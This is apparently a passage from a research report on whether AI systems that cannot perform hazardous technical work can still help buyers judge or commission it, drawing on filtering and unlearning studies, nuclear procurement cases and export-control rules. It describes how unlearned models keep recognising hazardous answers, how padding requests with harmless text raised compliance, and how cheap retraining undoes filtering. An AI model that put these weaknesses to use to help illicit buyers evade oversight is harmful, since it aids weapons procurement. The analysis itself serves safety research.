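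Hiring a second expert to inspect the work helps because the inspector earns the same fee whether or not the work passes. Suppose that 70 of every 100 deliveries are sound, and that the inspector passes 90 per cent of sound ones and 20 per cent of unsound ones. The buyer then accepts 63 sound deliveries and 6 unsound ones, so 91 per cent of accepted deliveries are sound. With an incompetent inspector who passes 90 per cent of everything, only 70 per cent are sound, the same as with no inspection. The buyer needs no technical knowledge to read the inspector's verdict, but still has to tell a good inspector from a bad one, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

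Duplicate orders don't require the buyer to recognise any expert. Suppose the dairy wants to know whether a certain steel will resist its cleaning fluid. It asks three suppliers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, and it goes with the majority. If the suppliers' errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

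The dairy raises its chance of a correct answer from 70 to 78.4 per cent without learning any metallurgy. Five suppliers would raise it to about 84 per cent. The dairy could also act only when all three suppliers agree, which would happen 37 per cent of the time, and their answer would then be right 93 per cent of the time.

The gain disappears if the suppliers' errors coincide. If all three look up the answer in the same handbook, they are right or wrong together, and three answers are no more reliable than one. If they share a handbook for half of such questions and work independently on the rest, the majority is right 74.2 per cent of the time. If each supplier has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, perhaps because the question invites a common error, the majority does worse than a single supplier and is right just 35 per cent of the time.

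Voting also works only for questions with a few possible answers. Three designs for a pressure vessel will all differ, so there is no majority to follow. A buyer can break the job into yes-or-no questions for suppliers, but somebody has to know which questions matter. If the buyer doesn't think to ask about fatigue, votes on which steel to use won't bring it up.

An AI system with evaluative knowledge could replace the second expert and suggest questions to put to several suppliers. This mostly saves a lawful buyer money, but it also lets a buyer with something to hide avoid involving a person who might go to the police, so long as the developer isn't monitoring how people use the system.

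### Libya's purchased programme

Few clear cases of illegal buyers are publicly known, because those who succeed quietly leave no record. One of the best known is Libya, which bought uranium enrichment equipment for its nuclear programme from a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts, and in December Libya announced that it would give up the programme. By then it had spent years and a great deal of money but had no working enrichment plant.

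Libya clearly lacked evaluative knowledge. Its officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, that nobody in the country was competent to evaluate the weapon design documents it had received. But Libya also had few engineers who could assemble and run the equipment it bought, and inspectors found much of it still in crates. Being able to judge a product may be enough for a buyer who receives it finished, but not for one who has to assemble it from thousands of parts.

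Historians disagree about the main reason Libya's nuclear programme failed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Unclear Physics* (2016), compares Libya with Iraq and puts much of the blame on the Libyan state, whose institutions Muammar Gaddafi had weakened so much that they could hardly plan or supervise a large technical project. On her account, a good adviser on deliveries would not have solved the main problem. David Albright, in *Peddling Peril* (2010), puts more weight on the suppliers, a network that had agreed to provide a nearly complete plant before an intelligence operation broke it up. If he is right, Libya's ignorance mattered less than it seems, because the sellers meant to make up for it, and the programme failed when they could no longer deliver.

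Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock argued in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005) that many years of combined pressure and diplomacy persuaded Gaddafi to stop the programme, while others gave more credit to the threat of force after the invasion of Iraq. When a programme is abandoned under pressure, we can't tell how far it would have gone.

The Libyans' limited ability to evaluate what they bought was therefore one obstacle among several, and probably not the decisive one. With better judgement, they might have realised sooner that their deliveries were incomplete, but they would still have lacked engineers, a capable bureaucracy and another supplier. The case fits the earlier point that checking adds little while some other step is still nearly impossible.

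### Red mercury

The main problem for buyers in the red mercury frauds was that they didn't know what to ask for. From the late 1970s, and especially after the Soviet Union collapsed, black-market sellers offered a substance of that name and claimed it had extraordinary nuclear uses. Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that no such material existed. The samples police seized were ordinary substances, often common mercury compounds or dyed mercury.

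These buyers wanted something that doesn't exist, so no amount of skill could have got it for them. They failed at the specification, before there was anything to test. Someone who knew the subject would have abandoned the purchase at once. In this case the buyers wasted money and time because they didn't know this, and that protected the public.

Samuel Cohen, the American physicist known for inventing the neutron bomb, insisted for years that red mercury was real, although most specialists rejected the idea. Nobody has established who started the story. Some writers suspect intelligence services that wanted to trap buyers, and others blame only swindlers. Some of the apparent buyers were undercover police or journalists, so the number of offers is a poor guide to how many people were fooled.

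The fraud also continued after it was exposed. C. J. Chivers reported in *The Doomsday Scam* (New York Times Magazine, 2015) that the Islamic State had asked a smuggler to find red mercury, more than twenty years after newspapers began calling it a hoax. Anyone who looked could have found the correct judgement, but some buyers either did not look or did not believe it. An AI system that repeated the warning would have added almost no hazard. A system that also told a disappointed buyer what to order instead would be much more worrying, because it would be correcting the specification.

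Both cases come from a record that overrepresents failure, because police and historians investigate frauds and defeated programmes, while an illegal purchase that worked may stay hidden. The cases show that ignorant buyers can waste a fortune, but not how often this happens.

### Written instructions and skilled hands

If written instructions could replace skill, a buyer would have less need to hire anyone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this in laboratory biology with 153 novices. Some could use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and the others had only the internet. The team registered its plan in advance and had independent judges decide who had succeeded.

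Only 5.2 per cent of novices with AI help (about four people) and 6.6 per cent of those without it (about five) completed the core sequence of tasks. The models of the time already outperformed experts on written tests about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, but this did not translate into finished laboratory work. Hong and colleagues point out that written tests don't measure hands-on skill or whether a novice can get expert advice from a model and apply it during a long task.

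With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. At the upper end, AI help would nearly double the success rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared.

The trial tested whether novices could do the work themselves, not whether they could commission it. If written methods help a novice so little, a developer who removes them from the restricted system may prevent less harm than the amount of missing knowledge suggests. And if the work depends on hands-on skill, a buyer still has to find people who have it, so advice on whom to hire and how to judge the result could be more useful than a recipe. However, a novice who can't carry out a protocol may not be able to carry out the checks either. Reading a pressure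 gauge takes no practice, but many laboratory tests do, and a buyer without that practice would have to hire someone for those too.

### AI agents as buyers

In 2026, AI agents mostly hired people for errands. One job on RentAHuman, a website where agents can post jobs, was to count pigeons in Washington. The agent can check that the worker sent a plausible number, and perhaps that a photograph shows the right square. It can't check the count itself unless the worker films every pigeon, so the count is a credence good for the agent.

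An agent also could not rely on the site's "complete" label, because few of the jobs with that label in Mehta and Deshkumar's snapshot showed any worker hired. The substitutes for expertise suggest how agents might handle harder purchases. An agent can easily place duplicate orders, since it can write to ten suppliers in seconds. It could pay three people to count the same pigeons and compare the figures. But workers who answer from home may all ask the same chatbot and repeat its mistakes, in which case comparing their answers won't reveal the mistakes. If the agent runs on the same model as the chatbot, it may also find those mistakes convincing.

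How much an agent can check depends mostly on whether the work itself arrives as data. If it orders software, it can run the program and try thousands of inputs. If it orders a measurement, it can check the arithmetic in the report, but it can't see whether the laboratory tested the right sample, or any sample at all. The usual remedy is to include a sample with a known answer. A dairy that sends ten bottles of milk for a fat measurement can add one whose fat content it already knows, and distrust the whole report if that figure is wrong. An agent could arrange this without knowing how to measure fat, but it would need a trustworthy person to prepare and label the bottles.

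## Whether training can remove the ability to do and leave the ability to judge

An agent can check the technical work it orders only as well as its evaluative knowledge allows, and that knowledge depends on how its developer trained it. The two main ways to remove a subject from a model are filtering its training data and unlearning. Either could remove productive knowledge and leave evaluative knowledge, even if the developer meant to remove both. Razin and colleagues showed that such a mismatch is possible when they trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles and it never produced one. Experiments on filtering and unlearning give some idea of how likely the mismatch is to happen by accident.

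### How filtering works

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in passages of text. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token more likely. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, so a model with a high loss on medical text has learned little of what medical writers usually say. Filtering happens before training. The developer decides what counts as part of the subject, builds a classifier to recognise it, and removes whatever the classifier flags.

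O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in two stages because running a classifier on hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of computation. First, a program searched every document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further review. A classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples could then check the rest and restore the harmless ones.

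The team's stricter version removed every document the word search had flagged, without using the classifier. This cut 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. The looser version made the same cut in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96 per cent. Both versions tended to remove too much. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

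Removing a whole document is wasteful when only one paragraph is about the subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared filtering individual tokens with filtering whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, a neighbouring subject. To label tokens, they ran text through an existing language model and used a tool that splits the model's internal activity into thousands of features, each with a short description. They chose 600 features with medical descriptions. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. They then trained a smaller classifier on these labels and used it to identify medical tokens in the training data. The classifier disagreed with the labels on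 about 11 per cent of tokens.

Rathi and Radford handled the flagged tokens in two ways. In removal, they replaced each token with a placeholder. In loss masking, they left the tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. Loss masking comes close to a direct attempt to separate the two kinds of knowledge, since the model sees medical writing but never learns to produce it.

### How unlearning works

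The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights to make texts on the unwanted subject less likely. Other subjects depend on the same weights, so developers usually add some protection for them. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a common baseline, trains the model to shift its activations, the numbers passed between its layers, towards a random direction for texts on the unwanted subject and to keep them the same for other texts.

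Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposes a stricter form of protection. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by a set of weights, and that unlearning would add a change *U* to those weights. Ronchetti's method adds this instead:

*U*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ)

The columns of *V* are perpendicular unit vectors that capture most of the layer's activity on harmless requests about the subject, and *I* is the identity matrix. Any input that is a combination of these vectors can be written as *Vc*, where *c* is a list of numbers. Then (*I* − *VV*ᵀ)*Vc* = *Vc* − *Vc* = 0, so the change has no effect on that input.

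Suppose, in two dimensions, that all harmless requests point east or west, and a hazardous one points three units east and four units north. The change can then act only on the four units north. In the layers that Ronchetti altered, on average, 8 per cent of the dimensions captured 95 per cent of the activity on harmless requests, so most dimensions were largely free for unlearning.

### Models learn to judge first and forget it last

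*The Future of Facts* provides the clearest evidence on the order in which models gain and lose the two abilities. It describes an experiment with 150 invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Because the facts were new, the team knew exactly how much each model had read about them. The team trained eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four open families, on ten rewordings of each fact. During training, the team tested whether the models could name the cure, confirm the correct one and reject a wrong one. The score for judging was the average of the last two results, so a model that said yes to everything would get 50 per cent.

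All four families learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could judge well above chance but produce almost no correct answers. The gap usually closed with more training, although one of the smaller models still had one at the end.

Part of the reason may be that judging an answer takes only a yes or a no, while producing one means getting every token right. If a name has four tokens and a half-trained model has an even chance of getting each one right, the model will write the whole name about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). The same partial knowledge could be enough to tell the name from a different one.

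The team then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed quickly, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score. This difference was greatest in the larger models and in those that had been trained on the invented facts for longer.

A filter that misses some mentions of a fact could therefore leave a model able to judge the fact but not to produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training data mention a fact 1,000 times, and that a model needs 20 mentions to judge it and 100 to produce it. A filter that left between 20 and 99 mentions would then have this effect.

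| Share of mentions removed | Mentions left | Can the model judge the fact? | Can it produce the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| 95% | 50 | Yes | No |
| 99% | 10 | No | No |

Facts that appear more often in the training data would need a stricter filter. If a fact appears 10,000 times, a filter that removes 99 per cent of the mentions leaves 100, and the model can both judge and produce the fact. A single filter could therefore leave a model with different abilities for different facts in the same subject. The developer would need to test judging separately, because the loss could fall steadily in the experiment while the gap between judging and producing opened and closed.

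Finished commercial models show a similar pattern for real facts. When the team asked GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model, for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When given a score to judge, it accepted correct ones 80 per cent of the time and rejected wrong ones 88 per cent of the time.

Suppose a buyer has conflicting reports of such a score from two suppliers, one of them right, and asks the model whether each is right. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the right report 70 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4 per cent of the time (0.20 × 0.12). In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither. The buyer would learn more from these verdicts than from asking the model for the score.

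Replacing a fact had a different effect. When the team changed the cure in every training sentence and continued training, the models began to give the new cure when asked but still accepted the old one as well. A developer who tried to overwrite dangerous knowledge with falsehoods might similarly end up with a model that gives the false answer but still recognises the true one.

O'Brien and colleagues had a separate model rewrite documents to contain errors, then added them to their filtered training data. This brought no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and scores on the removed subject often went up. The team suspects that the documents failed to teach the models a coherent set of false beliefs and instead made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

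The experiment shows that a model can keep the ability to judge facts after losing the ability to produce them. Deliberate unlearning may not have the same effect, because these models forgot the facts through training on other material. The invented facts were also all single statements, such as the name of a cure, whereas judging a plan or delivered work means combining many facts.

### What thorough filtering removes

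Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one in the style of the American licensing exam. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects, except for slightly lower scores in biology after token filtering.

The token-filtered models also did badly on open questions like those people type into search engines. Another AI model graded the answers and rated the filtered models' correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The filtered models were therefore bad at both picking out correct medical answers and producing them.

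The filtered models also had higher loss on medical text. After token removal, the largest model predicted such text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. After document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

The filtered models could still recognize medical text in a coarse way. Rathi and Radford fitted a simple classifier to each model's activations to separate medical tokens from others. In the larger filtered models it did almost as well as in unfiltered ones, and this recognition was enough to train some of them to refuse medical questions. But the classifier did poorly at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease.

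Rathi and Radford suspect that the filtered models were only separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Someone who reads no Finnish can see that a page isn't in English, but can't tell a contract from a recipe. Similarly, such a model might identify an order as medical but have little basis for judging whether it was handled well. However, the classifier shows only what information the activations contain, and a model may make better or worse use of that information when it answers a question.

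Loss masking does not seem to have produced models that could judge medicine but not write about it. On the questions in the style of the licensing exam, the token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one, even though the loss-masked model had medical text in its input throughout training. That exposure still had an effect, because the largest loss-masked model later caught up on medical text with less than a quarter of the further training the removal model needed.

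In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested their models in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the model saw four answers and chose one. In the other, known as a cloze test, the software measured how likely the model found each answer separately, so the model could not compare them. Filtering lowered the models' scores to chance on the cloze test, but not all the way to chance on the multiple-choice version.

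This could mean that the models kept some evaluative knowledge, since they did better when they could compare answers, or that they had learned tricks for multiple-choice tests. The team found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original version of the test, where guessing would score 25. The unfiltered model had reached only about 50 per cent. The team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions, but some shortcuts may remain.

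### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

Filtered models can use facts that someone puts in the prompt, so they can regain some ability to judge by reading. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of research papers on the removed subject and asked each question with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary.

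Suppose a system knows nothing about welding, and a dairy gives it a standard that permits gas pores of up to 2 millimetres in a certain weld. If the inspection report mentions a 3-millimetre pore, the system can reject the weld. But it may not know whether the dairy sent the right standard, or whether the inspector used a method that would have shown a crack.

The 1,000 questions tested only the simpler of these skills. The team had asked for questions that would be hard for a non-expert without the summary and very easy with it, so the models mostly had to find a fact and match it to an option. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can search for a passage can read it without the model's help. The system would help more if it had to apply a long standard to hundreds of reports, or if its user couldn't follow the passage.

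Circuit breaking, an unlearning method, closed this gap where filtering could not. It trains a model so that its activations on harmful examples end up at right angles to what they were before. Models trained this way did poorly on the questions even when the supplied text contained the answer. Circuit breaking therefore interfered with the use of new information as well as with recall, which is what a developer would need to stop a system from judging with knowledge supplied to it. But none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text.

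### A model that refused but still recognised the answers

In Ronchetti's test, unlearning made a model comply with far fewer hazardous requests but barely reduced its ability to recognise correct answers about hazardous computer security. The test used 519 hazardous requests about computer security and similar subjects, each paired with a harmless one. Before unlearning, Qwen3.5-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, complied with 93 of the hazardous requests (17.92 per cent). Afterwards it complied with 8 (1.54 per cent) and still answered all the harmless ones. Its score on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about hazardous computer security fell only from 49.32 to 48.01 per cent, a difference of 26 questions.

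If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its expected score is

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

On this simple assumption, the model knew about 32 per cent of the answers before unlearning and about 31 per cent after. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steered the model towards refusing and did not erase the facts. Someone who had already narrowed a problem to a few options could still ask the model to choose between them, which is much like asking it to judge rival proposals.

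The other three models in the study support this reading. The table gives percentages before and after the same treatment. They come from a separate measurement that also included Qwen, whose compliance fell by less than 91.4 per cent in that measurement.

| Model | Hazardous requests answered | Hazardous multiple choice | General knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
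| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

SmolLM3 almost never refused anything before unlearning, and it didn't start afterwards. According to Ronchetti, unlearning made technical answers less likely, and models that already tended to refuse did so instead of answering. Granite did lose much of its hazardous knowledge, but also much of its general knowledge. The method did not remove the hazardous facts and leave the rest intact in any of these cases.

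The compliance test recorded only whether a model answered or refused, not whether its answers were right. It therefore can't show that the model lost productive knowledge, and the model may have been able to answer some of the requests it refused. Qwen's compliance after unlearning also rose from 1.54 to 15.80 per cent when harmless text preceded each request, which suggests that it kept much of the ability.

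The other weakness is that the multiple-choice score may partly reflect shortcuts rather than knowledge. Under the formula, a model that scored 46 per cent by always picking the longest answer would seem to know 28 per cent of the subject without reading the questions. The 46 per cent figure comes from the biology part of the benchmark, whereas Ronchetti used the computer security part, without removing the questions that a model could guess. If shortcuts account for much of the score, it would have stayed up even if the model had lost the knowledge. The paper is also a preprint by one author, tests small models, and doesn't compare the method directly with RMU or other established forms of unlearning.

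### How long the ignorance lasts

The *Deep Ignorance* models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the removed subject. They also did not regain the knowledge from training on ordinary encyclopedia text, although the same kind of training quickly undid circuit breaking. If text with nothing about the subject can bring the answers back, circuit breaking must have left the knowledge in the weights.

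Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with something like unlearning during training. In their method, DETER, the model trains on filtered data, but after every 50 ordinary steps it takes one step of gradient ascent on medical documents that the filter removed. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. For models with about a billion parameters, the results were:

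| Method | Medical tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with DETER | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. DETER damaged the models' knowledge of biology somewhat more than filtering alone did. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the largest model's training text.

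It is also far less than the roughly 300 million tokens that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood. The studies differ in subject and model size, but much of the difference is probably due to what they measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it predicted medical writing. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of a subject long before it learns the facts.

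How well a model predicts text may also be a poor guide to when its ability to judge returns. In the experiment with invented facts, the loss on the original sentences rose as the models stopped producing the facts, but it was a poor indicator of whether they could still judge them. The models had also learned to judge the facts before they learned to produce them. A partly retrained model might therefore recover its ability to judge sooner than one would expect from the figures for medical text, though neither study of medical filtering measured this.

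Filtering was cheap to undo in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports on models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained without one class of proteins. Filtering made the models worse at filling gaps in such proteins, and the two largest also became worse at ranking altered versions, a task closer to judging. The loss was greater in larger models, and performance on other proteins hardly changed. But modest further training on the missing class restored almost all of the lost performance, at a computing cost of about $80 for the largest model.

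The same paper estimates that retraining a *Deep Ignorance* model would cost less than $100 in computing, given a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues expect the dataset to be the main obstacle. The collections they used for retraining and testing, together with related ones, had cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering is therefore likely to remain effective longest where good texts on the subject are scarce. If a developer keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers retrain the model, these figures matter less than what users can put in the prompt.

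### How far the pattern holds

There is fairly good evidence that thorough filtering removes the ability to judge work along with the ability to do it, at least for facts. The medical models lost both abilities, and the *Deep Ignorance* models lost most of both. This supports the view that a model will have little evaluative knowledge to worry about in a subject its developer has filtered out. The results with invented facts suggest that a partial filter may be an exception, removing only the ability to produce.

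Unlearning is less predictable. Ronchetti's method left multiple-choice scores almost unchanged in three of four models, but in the *Deep Ignorance* tests, circuit breaking lowered these scores more than filtering did. Glarou and Jaggi found that adding RMU made filtered models much worse at medical questions, until further training undid most of the effect. Unlearning often removes a model's ability to produce answers but leaves its ability to recognize them, though some methods temporarily suppress both. A developer who relies on unlearning can't assume that either ability is permanently gone.

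None of the six studies asked a model to judge a finished piece of technical work. An exam question offers a few short answers that always include the right one, but a buyer may have to notice that a test is missing from a forty-page report. A model could do well on the exam and still miss the omission.

A model could also score near chance on a medical exam and still be useful for commissioning and checking medical work. If a supplier's report gives the test pressure as 15 bar on one page and 1.5 on another, the model can spot the contradiction with no knowledge of pressure vessels. It can also redo the arithmetic, compare the delivery with the order and request an explanation when two suppliers disagree. Filtering one subject out of the training data leaves these general skills intact.

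It is also unclear whether the results would hold for much larger models. Filtering worked better as models grew in Rathi and Radford's experiments and in the protein study, and the larger models in the experiment with invented facts kept more of their ability to judge. But Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few in the prompt. The largest model trained on filtered data in these studies had 6.9 billion parameters, and its makers did not train it to compete with other models of its size.

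Medicine may also be a poor guide to dangerous subjects. People write about illness everywhere, from cookery pages to novels, so a filter has to find many scattered mentions. A narrow technical subject appears in fewer places, which should make its texts easier to remove. But a model may be able to work out more of a narrow subject from the neighbouring sciences that the developer wants to keep. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related problem with their own filter, which looks for text about medicine and may miss other text that helps a model with medicine.

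## How secrecy rules and inspections separate requirements from methods

Filtering and unlearning change what a model knows. Limiting what each document or measurement reveals can also separate the knowledge needed to judge technical work from the knowledge needed to do it. Governments have long used such limits so that people could order, sell or inspect technical work without learning how to do it.

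### What a replacement must do and how to make it

The US Department of Defense may buy a part from one company and later want a replacement from another. The second company needs to know what the part must do, but the first does not want to give away its manufacturing methods. The department's standard contract clause, *Rights in Technical Data* (2025), defines two types of data to deal with this conflict.

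Form, fit and function data describe the physical, functional and performance characteristics an item must have and any tests it must pass to qualify. They include only enough detail to identify an interchangeable item. Detailed manufacturing or process data describe the "steps, sequences, and conditions" the manufacturer uses to make the item.

For the dairy's pressure vessel, the form, fit and function data would include the volume, working pressure, test pressure and position of the pipe connections. The welding current and the order of the seams would be manufacturing data. A detailed drawing of the welded joints fits neither definition well, because it shows more than a buyer needs to find a replacement but doesn't list the steps for making one.

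The government gets unlimited rights in form, fit and function data even if the company paid for all the development, so it can pass the data to a competitor. When the company paid, the government normally gets only limited rights in the manufacturing data. It can't use those data to make the item or release them outside the government without permission, apart from exceptions such as emergency repairs. Another exception lets it show a foreign government limited-rights data, other than manufacturing data, for evaluation. In a software contract on CapEdge, a site that republishes company filings, form, fit and function data cover what a program does and how well it must perform, but not its source code, algorithms or formulas.

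These rules show that people can write a useful specification and attach tests to it without disclosing the methods. They are much weaker evidence that a specification is harmless, because they exist to protect a company's investment. If the government paid for all the development, it gets unlimited rights in the methods too. vLex's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplements*, a copy of a notice about the rules, describes form, fit and function data as "top-level" data that a company gains no competitive advantage by withholding. That judgement concerns rival manufacturers, who mostly know already what such a product has to do. Someone who doesn't know what to order could learn a lot more from the same data.

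### Export controls on specifications and tests

The procurement clause groups qualification tests with the requirements, but export controls, which are meant to protect national security, group testing with production. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs US controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its *Definitions of Terms* defines technology as the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, which can take the form of specifications. Production includes inspection, testing and quality assurance, so the government can control instructions for testing an item on the same terms as instructions for making it.

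Some of this information needs no licence, because many controls apply only to "required" technology, the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. In BIS's example, the government controls a product if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Technologies A, B and C together can make one that reaches 399 megahertz, and adding D and E gets it to 400. Only D and E are required technology, even though nobody could make the controlled product without A, B and C.

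This is a legal version of marginal hazard, since it depends on what a piece of information adds to what a manufacturer could do without it. It would probably exclude most knowledge of testing. A frequency meter works as well at 399 megahertz as at 400, so knowing how to use one isn't specific to the controlled product. But suppose that, unlike in BIS's example, A, B and C occasionally produced an item that happened to run at 400 megahertz. A test that identified those items would then let the factory supply the controlled product, and a regulator could reasonably call the test required.

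BIS also defines "build-to-print" technology, which lets a capable manufacturer make an item from engineering drawings without learning how the designers arrived at it. The definition excludes design methods, engineering analysis and detailed manufacturing know-how. It includes acceptance, test and inspection criteria only if the manufacturer needs them to verify that the item is acceptable. A factory with only this technology could make and check the part, but might not know why it failed or how to improve it. The rules are therefore based on the assumption that someone can know enough to make a part without understanding it well enough to diagnose its failures.

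Foreign buyers are treated more generously and can learn enough to choose and maintain a product, though not enough to make one. Under the licence exception in eCFR's *Technology and software*, a seller may send to any destination the data that normally accompany a bid, as long as they do not reveal the detailed design or how to manufacture the item. The stated purpose of this limit is to withhold detail that would let the buyer start production. After a lawful sale, the seller may also provide the minimum information needed to install, operate, check and repair the product.

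The exception comes close to withholding only the methods. It is a reasonable policy partly because the government can still refuse a licence to ship the product after the seller has sent a quotation abroad, according to a note to the exception. By contrast, an AI developer who lets a restricted system advise buyers cannot control whether a supplier delivers.

The targets of export controls are also public. Exporters can't obey a rule they can't read, so the government publishes a list of controlled items, often with the performance level at which control begins. Anyone can learn from the list which properties worry the government. The authorities evidently accept this so that companies can follow the rules, and rely instead on controlling the goods and the methods.

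### The bird flu papers

In late 2011, *Science* and *Nature* were considering papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus, one from a team led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other from a team led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the work.

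The "other details" included some of the findings, so the board's line did not separate results from methods. The board thought these findings would be as useful to an imitator as the methods, and its members defended this position in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (Berns and colleagues, 2012).

Some critics thought even this cut would come too late, because the result itself was the hazard. Fouchier had described his work at a conference that September, so other scientists already knew the experiment had succeeded. In Bostrom's terms, a demonstration can be enough to make others try. Many virologists also considered the methods fairly standard. If they were right, omitting the methods from the journals would do little to hinder a skilled imitator. In genetics, an exact description of a product can also replace much of the method, since companies make DNA to order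 from a written sequence.

Opponents argued that people who monitor bird flu in the wild needed the details to know what to look for. The board had hoped that officials could share the full papers with such people privately, but nobody found a workable way to decide who qualified or to keep the papers from spreading. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board reviewed revised versions in March and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

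The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad. He obtained one, but his institution challenged the requirement in court, arguing that the work was basic scientific research and so exempt. A court rejected this argument in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether the work was exempt. BIS defines basic scientific research as work done mainly to learn fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. That definition is hard to apply to an experiment whose result has practical uses for both defenders and attackers.

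The main lesson of the board's reversal is that it could find no version of the papers from which defenders could learn what to look for without everyone else also learning what to aim for. The reversal does not prove that removing details is useless, because the authors had revised their papers, the US government had just announced a new policy for overseeing such research, and six members still voted against publishing one of the papers in full.

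### Comparing two objects without looking inside

Nuclear inspectors must check whether an object is a warhead without learning how it works, because its owner, usually called the host, keeps the design secret. A country that has agreed to dismantle warheads could dismantle dummies and hide the real ones, so inspectors must be able to recognise a warhead and reject anything else (*Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, 2026).

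One approach is to agree on a list of properties, called attributes, and test each object for them. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, point out that a list accurate enough to describe real warheads may be secret. The list may also be incomplete, so a fake could pass every test. A host who knows the thresholds also knows which kinds of cheating will go undetected.

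An information barrier, made of electronics, can hide the measurements and show the inspectors only a green or red light. Both sides then have to trust the electronics, because a hidden function could leak the design to the inspectors or show a green light for a fake.

The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way around both problems in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this protocol, the statement is that two objects are the same. The equipment never records the secret measurements, so it contains no secret data that needs protecting.

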